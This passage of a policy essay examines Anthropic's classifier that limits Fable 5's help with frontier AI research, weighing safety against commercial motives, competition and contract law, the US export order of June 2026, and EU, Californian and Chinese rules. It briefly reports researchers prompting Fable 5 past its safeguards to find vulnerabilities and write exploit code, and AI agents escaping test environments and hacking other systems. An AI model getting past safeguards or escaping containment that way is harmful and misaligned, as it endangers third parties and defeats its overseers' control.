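Anthropic tests its models before release and sees the traffic afterwards, so it usually learns first what a model can do and how people misuse it. It can also act on this quickly. It replaced the hidden safeguard within days, and it has retrained its biology and cybersecurity classifiers several times since June. A regulator would probably not have finished its first rule by now, because it would have to draft the rule, consult on it and defend it in court.

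The company also owns the service, and a business can ordinarily choose its customers. Anthropic was turning rivals away before it built a classifier for that purpose. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* (Brookings, 2026) lists three cases. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran on Claude, when OpenAI was close to buying the start-up. That August Anthropic cut off OpenAI, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor, another company's coding tool.

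A contract may not be enough, because a rival can reach Claude through someone else's product, as the xAI case shows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that the company is "not perfectly good" at keeping other AI developers from using its models internally. A classifier checks a request regardless of which account or tool sent it.

This argument is strongest for foreign rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who understood these rivals to be the main target, considers terms of service and account bans almost useless against them. The national-security reason Anthropic gave in June, protecting the lead in chips and chip software, concerns the same rivals. An engineer at a Chinese chipmaker who wants Claude to write faster kernels has little reason to fear an American lawsuit, but a refusal still stops the work.

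In June, experts consulted by The Next Web (2026) thought the restriction would make it very hard for Chinese developers to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their work. If they were right, the effect lasted at most six weeks, because Anthropic then released Opus 5 without the safeguard.

Mowshowitz gave the fullest defence of a visible limit. He thinks Anthropic may legitimately stop others from using Fable 5 to build competing models, whether for safety or business reasons, and he suspects it has some of each. He also argues that a customer who gets Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 for 5% of requests is still better off, because the alternative was Opus for every request. In his view, critics wrongly compare Fable 5 with the unrestricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic was never going to sell to the public.

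That reasoning works well for cybersecurity and biology, where the danger had kept Anthropic from releasing such a model. It works less well for AI research, because Anthropic could have released Fable 5 with the other classifiers and no restrictions on AI research, as it did a few weeks later with Opus 5.

A developer may also want to restrict access to protect its own methods, though it would rather not say so publicly. A model trained on the company's code and internal documents might reveal those methods to a rival who asks the right questions. Anthropic has not given this as a reason for the safeguard.

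### Which objections the reversal answered

Some of the harshest criticism in June was about secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour, as Goldman reported. His point was that the policy had damaged Anthropic's credibility, which is a narrower claim than saying the argument is correct. Mowshowitz, who says he agrees with Ball, says they both think Anthropic should have known better but quickly did the right thing, and that the remaining restrictions are crude but basically necessary. Ball announced soon afterwards that he was joining OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, as Page reported in The Free Press.

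Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton University, told the Wall Street Journal that this was one of the first times a company's guardrail had met "uniform disdain", and called the anger justified. Others in AI research said in the same report, carried by Mint, that Anthropic had set a dangerous precedent by admitting that it silently interfered with its model. The visible version removes most of that worry for Fable 5, but another developer could still try the same thing and might not mention it in a system card.

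Other objections concern the limit itself, and the reversal did not address them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted in Interconnects that Anthropic was within its rights to filter biology and cybersecurity requests openly. But he thinks people who study AI outside the leading companies are crucial to keeping it safe, and that the AI research measure restricts them. He also thinks developers should not design such safeguards alone, because safety research depends on shared information.

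Lambert doubts that one company could keep control anyway. He took Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude as a sign that governments will eventually want either to control powerful AI or to have it open to everyone. He prefers open models, which people can inspect and modify. His worry about trust is persuasive, since a researcher cannot plan years of work around a tool that its maker may restrict next month. But open models are equally available to the developers Anthropic considers careless.

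Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, put the complaint more bluntly, saying that Anthropic seemed to be telling the public it didn't trust anybody else to do AI research. The Next Web also reported that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, said Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models efficiently. That work resembles the chip software Anthropic wants to protect, but SemiAnalysis does not sell a rival to Claude.

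Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argues that concentrating these abilities in one company slows science as a whole. His example is researchers who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease and find that Claude becomes less capable when they reach the AI part of the work. Anthropic says the safeguard does not affect most AI research, and a laboratory that trains a small model to read scans should rarely trigger it. A team training a large model on protein or genetic data is more likely to trigger it, because the team needs the same distributed training software as a company building a chatbot. The biology classifier, which Anthropic has since loosened, was probably a bigger obstacle to medical research in June.

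The immunologist Derya Unutmaz, whom the biology classifier had blocked, called it a "nightmare scenario" that one company can decide which questions people may ask. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that companies make trade-offs between safety and capability in secret while racing each other, and that governments should fund open-source models whose origins and biases are publicly known. A public model would give researchers an alternative, so any one company's decision would matter less. It would help with frontier work only if it were nearly as good as the models it replaced.

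### Telling caution from self-interest

Anthropic would benefit from limiting its rivals even if everything it says about safety is true. It filed confidentially to go public about a week before it released Fable 5. Brookings cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of the $37 billion market for business use of AI models by the end of 2025, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. A company that wanted only to protect that lead could build the same classifier, with the same examples of restricted work, as a company that wanted only to slow a dangerous race, so a refused customer could not tell which kind of company had built it.

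Anthropic's past conduct is some evidence of a commercial motive. When it cut off Windsurf, its chief science officer gave a commercial reason, saying it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. In June, Anthropic described the new safeguard as a way to enforce its existing ban on building competing models. But an old commercial rule can serve a new safety purpose, so this history doesn't show that the safety reason is false.

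More useful evidence would come from choices that a purely self-interested company would find costly.

| Evidence | What a limit meant to reduce risk would look like | What a limit meant to protect market share would look like | What is known about Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Vetted researchers get the full model | No exemption, or one only for people who pose no commercial threat | No announced exemption for AI research |
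| Careful rivals | A rival with strong safeguards can get approval | No serious rival gets approval | The terms allow approval; no published criteria |
| Business partners | Partners face the same limits on AI research | Important partners are exempt | Mythos 5 partners faced none of the Fable 5 classifiers in June; Anthropic chose them for security work |
| Competing applications | The safeguard covers only work on frontier models | The safeguard also covers rival coding or legal tools | The safeguard covers frontier models; the contract also covers competing products |
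| The company's own research | The company limits its own use, or accepts outside checks on it | The company's own use is unrestricted | No matching limit; outside assessors have examined its research speed |

Exempting academics would be welcome, but it would be weak evidence that Anthropic restricts access for safety rather than commercial reasons, because academics rarely compete with it. Approving a real competitor would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic says it fears developers who lack safeguards comparable to its own, so in principle a rival that can prove it has them should qualify. Anthropic could publish the standard and let an outsider judge who meets it. If no competitor ever qualified, however strong its safeguards, it would be hard to avoid concluding that the motive was commercial.

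The absence of a limit on Anthropic's own research is more ambiguous. Jeremy Howard's proposal treats it as the main test of sincerity, but a company that sincerely believed it was the most careful developer would also keep working while it restricted others. Independent evidence that Anthropic used its lead for safety work would better distinguish the two motives. The missing safeguard on Opus 5 is also ambiguous, because a company with either motive would have wanted to include it.

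Customers can at least compare the visible classifier's behaviour with the reasons Anthropic gives for it. If the classifier began refusing requests to build coding assistants that compete with Claude Code, for example, the explanation about the pace of frontier research would not explain those refusals.

### What other developers forbid

Anthropic's spokesperson defended the ban on building competing models as standard across the industry. Developers' contracts broadly support this claim, though their wording differs. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) collected the clauses of eight developers, and several of those clauses have since changed.

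| Developer | What the contract forbids | Technical limit on help with AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Using the service to build a competing product or service, including training competing models, without approval | Yes, on some models |
| OpenAI | Using the model's output to develop competing AI models, with exceptions | None announced |
| Google | Using the Gemini API to develop models that compete with it | None announced |
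| Microsoft (2024 terms) | Using its AI services or their data to create, train or improve any other AI service | None announced |
| Meta | Llama 2 (2023): using the model or its output to improve other language models. Llama 3.1 (2024): no such ban, but models built from it must carry the Llama name | Not practical, because Meta released the weights |

Anthropic's clause is unusually broad because it covers products as well as models. Read literally, it would let Anthropic cut off a company that uses Claude to build a legal research tool, because Anthropic now sells legal tools too. The same wording appears in Anthropic's *K12 terms*, which govern its contracts with schools. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company terms, recorded the clause in the commercial terms this year.

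OpenAI's clause is narrower. Its *Business terms* forbid customers to use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, with some exceptions. Its services agreement has the same ban, "except for a Permitted Exception". A rival that pasted code written by GPT-6 Astra into its own training software would probably break this rule, since the code is output. But someone who builds a coding application on the model would not be developing a competing model. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add no separate restriction on AI research.

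OpenAI has not announced a classifier like Anthropic's either. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes protections against hacking, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards and misbehaviour by the model, but doesn't mention limiting how much the model helps customers with AI development. OpenAI does train the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. It could presumably adapt this method to restrict rivals' research, and customers might find that harder to notice than a labelled fallback.

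In March 2023, Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) prohibited using its services to develop any "machine learning models or related technology", which would have covered a student's spam filter. Google's later *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit only developing models that compete with the services, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists a ban on competitive model development among the current terms. Google has also restricted access to a model itself, a blunter method than contracts or classifiers. On 30 September it withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and gave it a limited release, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This limits every customer's AI research along with all their other uses.

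A developer with a broad contract and few technical measures still has a lot of discretion, because it can choose whom to enforce the contract against. Many customers probably break its terms every day, and the company can ignore most of them but suspend one that starts to worry it. A visible classifier is more even-handed in one respect, because it also applies to customers the company isn't worried about.

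### Would a court enforce the clauses?

At the end of 2024, Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, found that no developer had gone to court to enforce these terms. Developers had done little beyond suspending some accounts. Henderson and Lemley think the companies have good reason to avoid a test case, and that the bans on competition are among their weakest terms.

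The main problem is that developers probably don't own copyright in what their models write. Contract claims fall under state law, and American federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that try to recreate copyright by other means. Courts disagree about which contract claims this bars. In *ProCD*, a 1996 case, a federal appeals court let a seller enforce a contract over material that copyright might not protect, and several other courts have followed it. But when Genius, a site that publishes song lyrics, claimed that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms, the appeals court in New York held that copyright law barred the claim. Genius did not own the lyrics.

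A second case is closer to a dispute over AI output. The social network X sued Bright Data, a company that collects public data from websites, for breaking X's terms of service. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected X's claims over the copying and sale of that data, partly because X was trying to control posts that its users owned. Henderson and Lemley argue that a ban on training models with AI output has the same defects. Such a ban would also let developers claim that training on other people's writing is fair use while denying that argument to anyone who trains on their models' output.

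Terms of use also bind only the people who accept them. If a customer posts Claude's answers online and a rival collects them, the rival has not agreed to the terms.

These arguments matter most for distillation and less for the June safeguard, which blocks certain answers in the first place. Anthropic can decline a request without going to court, and a rival that wanted to force it to answer would have to find a law that requires it to serve customers. Because the contracts are weak, developers have a reason to build classifiers, and Henderson and Lemley advise them to rely more on technical measures than on contract terms. But Henderson and Lemley also consider bans on competition harmful, and want legislation, rather than companies' own rules, to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. By that standard, it would be reasonable for developers to use a classifier to block weapons research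 but not to block rivals.

### What competition law could say

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a clause against building competing AI models. American law gives a rival that is refused access little basis for a challenge. Brookings explains that refusing to deal with a competitor is not necessarily illegal, even for a monopoly. Anthropic does not have a monopoly, since American courts seldom find monopoly power at a share of around 40%. The market is still highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800 on an index that adds up the squares of the companies' shares. The three leaders alone bring the index to 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770.

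Anthropic's best defence is that rejected customers can go elsewhere. Brookings notes that OpenAI and Google sell comparable models, and that Chinese developers offer cheap open ones. But these alternatives weaken the safety case for acting alone. If a rival can get similar help from GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's refusal does little to slow it down. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the national-security reason, because it depends on the continued success of some of the developers Anthropic wants to hold back.

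The alternatives could also disappear, because all three leading companies have clauses that let them exclude competitors. Brookings warns that they may all enforce these clauses as they move into the same business applications. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes a rule modelled on net neutrality, which keeps internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Companies that sell access to their models could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in access, speed, cost or quality, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*. Ramzanali and Wheeler make the same case in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026). Brookings thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

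The rule would clearly cover a case like Windsurf's, but its effect on the frontier-development safeguard is less certain. A visible classifier that refuses the same request from every customer doesn't obviously discriminate, although Anthropic's account trust signals might. The hidden version would have been harder to defend because it deliberately lowered quality for selected customers. Much would also depend on whether a rival laboratory counts as similar to a university that sends the same request, and on whether safety is a reasonable ground for treating them differently.

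Some lawyers think such intervention would be premature. Barnett (2026) argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy* that regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain are acting in a young market before they can identify significant harm to competition. The objection has some force here, because nobody has shown that a developer fell behind when Anthropic refused to help it. But such harm would be hard to prove even if it were real, since a laboratory that loses access can rarely show what it would have built.

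Regulators have said little directly about the question. In 2024 the American, European and British authorities pledged to use their powers to protect competition in AI, according to Legal Newsline's *Justice Department and global counterparts issue joint statement on AI competition* (2024). Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, said the following year that open models remove a significant barrier for start-ups, as Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) reported. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, has said it is "very carefully monitoring" the inputs that AI depends on, according to Proskauer's *FTC Focus*.

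Consumer law might have been a more direct route against the hidden safeguard. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Proskauer notes that a December 2025 executive order told it to explain how that power applies to AI models. A customer who paid full price for a deliberately weakened answer from Fable 5 would have had an obvious complaint. Anthropic could have replied that it disclosed the measure in its system card, and a court would have had to decide whether a passage in a 319-page document was adequate disclosure. The visible version of the safeguard mostly removes this problem.

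If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to refuse the same customers, antitrust law would treat that agreement among competitors with much more suspicion than one company's decision to refuse them. The Justice Department and the FTC asked in February for comments on possible new guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, the Justice Department's current antitrust chief said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep cracking down on unlawful collaborations. Until the agencies offer clearer guidance, a developer runs less legal risk by writing its own rules about its rivals than by agreeing on a common rule with other developers, even if the common rule is fairer.

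## What can governments do, and what have they done?

A government can overrule a developer's choice of customers, and the US government did so three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless Anthropic first got a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Cybersecurity concerns prompted the order, not Anthropic's limit on AI research, but it shows how broadly existing law might apply. Lawmakers wrote few of the other available powers with AI research in mind.

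### The order of 12 June

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

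The US government sent Anthropic a letter directing it to suspend access to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence of the flaw. The ban covered people inside the United States as well as abroad. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), it made no exception for citizens of allied countries or for Anthropic's own foreign employees.

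Anthropic shut the models down completely because it could not sort its users by nationality, and the order took effect immediately. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order applied to foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French engineer in Chicago. Many requests also come from other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned those companies that they might break the rules if their internal tools sent a foreign employee's request to either model.

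The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a coalition of leading cybersecurity experts also argued that weaker models had the same problem.

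### How the order ended

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable 5 stayed under the ban. The government cleared Mythos 5 first even though it has fewer safeguards, presumably because its few users were already vetted.

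Anthropic meanwhile trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, citing the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The ban had lasted 18 days. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and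 computing power for testing them. None of the published promises concerned AI research.

The order also affected Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. Wingrove and Metz reported that, at the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

### Is using a model an export?

Export law mostly regulates goods, software and technical information that leave the country. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and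 Russia. A ban on every foreign national is much broader than the second rule, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for such a ban.

The order also depended on treating access to a model as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable 5 user receives no technology in this sense, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export.

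Commerce's best reply is that distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities without its weights. The Harvard essay points out that experts can likewise sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a stronger argument for controlling the weights or particular dangerous answers, such as working attack code, than for controlling all use of a model.

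No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress could settle it instead. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control the use of American technology over a network. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that the House text appears to cover finished online services, and so AI models, while the Senate text covers only rented computing infrastructure. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

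### Could Commerce restrict AI research this way?

As a side effect of a government ban, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5 without a licence from 12 to 26 June, even for research on the next model. Anthropic's own safeguard has never restricted its staff in this way. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and that a lasting one would make it hard for American companies to recruit foreign talent.

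A deliberate limit would probably restrict a purpose, such as training frontier models, rather than a whole model. According to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner, a supporter of the House bill, listed training AI systems "that evade human oversight" among the remote uses the bill should address. But Commerce would face the same problem as Anthropic's classifier, because a request rarely shows who is building what. Export law also doesn't restrict American users, so an American start-up with weak safeguards could keep using Claude, as could most of Anthropic's researchers.

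In November, BIS introduced a rule based on computing power, which is easier to measure than purpose. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any foreign data centre that will provide companies based in China and other restricted countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". By this measure of chip speed, one Nvidia H100 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the limit. A frontier pretraining run needs far more chips than that, so the rule would cover such a run but not most student projects. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

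The authority for this rule is also uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS's announcement (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

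The same rule removed an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS has therefore tightened control of the computers that foreign developers rent and dropped its only standing control on the models themselves.

### Other powers, and whether they cover AI research

The table shows what each power can do about the two kinds of use. None of these powers was designed to limit customers' AI research.

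| Power | Customers' AI research | The developer's own AI research |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Foreign customers, if access counts as an export | Foreign employees only |
| US executive order on testing | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's frontier AI law | Not covered | Disclosure of some risks |
| EU AI Act | Possibly, as a way to reduce systemic risk | Disputed |
| China's draft export controls | Access through apps and APIs exempt | Not covered |

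#### Testing before release in the United States

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary testing scheme. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A model that could do all of a laboratory's research but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing.

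Ten days later the same administration effectively recalled a model that was already on sale. The scheme also looks less voluntary because Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, while the tests and the threshold for inclusion stayed classified. In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers had largely missed the preview. If officials added AI research to the tests, the criteria might exclude rivals of the companies most likely to see those criteria early.

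#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, is the only one of these laws that explicitly covers a developer's internal use of its own models. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. These summaries are not automatically made public.

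The law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Faster AI research alone does not count. A company whose models doubled its pace of research would have to assess the danger only if it foresaw one of these outcomes. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to decide who may use a model or to make a company stop using one.

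#### The European Union

The European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate the models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Act's preamble mentions models "training other models" among possible systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society as a whole. The Commission could therefore ask a provider to limit the use of its models to train others as a safety measure. It would need to show that the risk was serious, and it has not announced any such request.

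The EU AI Act's power over a developer's own research is unclear. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory that used an unreleased model only to design its successor might argue that both exclusions apply.

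The Commission may soon have to take a position on how far the Act's research exemption extends. Reuters reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after AI agents at both companies got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption protects such testing, according to The Next Web. The Commission could answer that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape is not one. If the companies win this argument, the Act would do little to regulate the stage of development where most automated AI research happens.

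#### China

By July, China's commerce ministry was discussing with major technology companies whether to restrict exports of their best models, according to Business Standard. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

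The draft treats access in the opposite way from the American order in June. An engineer in Berlin could use a restricted Chinese model over the internet to debug a training run, but the company providing it would need permission to install it on a server in Berlin. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. These exemptions may appeal to Beijing partly because they keep Chinese models available to customers whom American companies turn away.

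### Asking the courts to decide

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

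The remedy they seek would stop the companies' internal research, which a limit on customers would not. It would also avoid the question of which customers to trust, because none of the defendants could continue. The case faces considerable obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property, though the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to fight the practice. A judge would then have to decide what counts as an advanced model and whether developing one is unfair. Developers outside the case could still continue, including the Chinese laboratories whose progress American officials worry about most.

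The Federal Trade Commission can act more narrowly, by investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices. It has opened such an investigation of several leading AI companies and expects to compel testimony and documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). That evidence could reveal a hidden safeguard that outside testing would miss, but Baker Botts does not list safeguards on AI research among the investigation's subjects. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies against using safety concerns to win rules that protect them from competition.

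### Anthropic's proposal for an agency

Two days before the Commerce letter, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. One of the four risks he named was automated research that could speed up the other three, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. That month Anthropic (2026) also published a detailed framework for an agency that could act on the test results.

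The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. At least every six months, they would publish a risk report covering any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell, among other things. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report and publish a review. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

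The agency could act if a developer failed to publish its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines or bar the developer from deploying further models. In extreme cases it could restrict access to models already on sale. Anthropic suggests several checks on this power. One would require the agency to go to court for each remedy, and another would forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

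With those checks in place, officials could not repeat the June order in the same way. Amazon's report would not have been enough without a finding from the developer's assessment or an evaluator, and officials would have had to treat models with the same weakness the same way. The checks would slow government action, although Anthropic would allow temporary emergency orders that lapse if a court does not uphold them.

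The proposal does less to control how companies use their own models for AI research. The reports would cover internal use, but the remedies mostly concern deploying models, and the framework leaves unclear whether an agency could order a company to stop using a model for its own research. No one would review a safeguard like the one on Fable 5 for fairness to customers. Congress is also considering a more direct power in the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill would require frontier companies to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model in an emergency. A company would also need that ability to obey an order to stop internal research.

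### Should governments decide?

Governments have two advantages over a developer: they can bind every company in their territory, including the one with the best model, and voters and courts can hold them to account. Reddie worries that regulating how people use AI turns companies into gatekeepers for strategic technology, even though their commercial interests may differ from the public's. An official deciding whether a rival laboratory may use Claude would at least not profit directly from refusing.

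But the June order was a poor example of accountability. Kessler said it had no interagency review because "is informed" letters don't require one. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer whose author supports AI oversight, asked who gets to make such a decision and on what evidence. The order ended a week after Legion sued, before a court could rule on it.

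The government's motives were also hard to judge because of its conflict with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over military use of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. Rozenshtein noted that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's label was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law. It accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That argument is easier to make because Anthropic had planned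 to weaken its answers to some customers without telling them.

National bias would probably shape any government limit on AI research. Anthropic says it fears careless developers, but nationality is a poor guide to carelessness. The June order treated a British safety researcher and a Chinese military engineer alike, and it did not restrict careless Americans. This matters less to someone mainly concerned about China's progress, who may prefer a crude rule that restricts foreign rivals to a more precise one that misses them.

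Of the things governments lack, expertise is the hardest to build quickly. CAISI can test whether a safeguard resists attack, and the NSA can test a model's hacking ability, but judging the danger of automated research takes different evidence. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data estimating the company's speed-up from AI, and its range was still wide. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release. An agency that set limits on AI research that quickly would have to rely on what the developer or a competitor chose to tell it.

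## Could an independent or shared body decide?

Some people would rather have a third party decide who can use AI systems for AI research, because a developer profits when its rivals fall behind and a government tends to sort people by nationality. No such body exists yet. The closest arrangement is trusted access, which Anthropic and OpenAI offer for cybersecurity and biology. A scheme for AI research might have similar rules.

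### Trusted access as it works now

Anthropic's first large scheme, Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations its unreleased Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it began in April with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. In June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic, and that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

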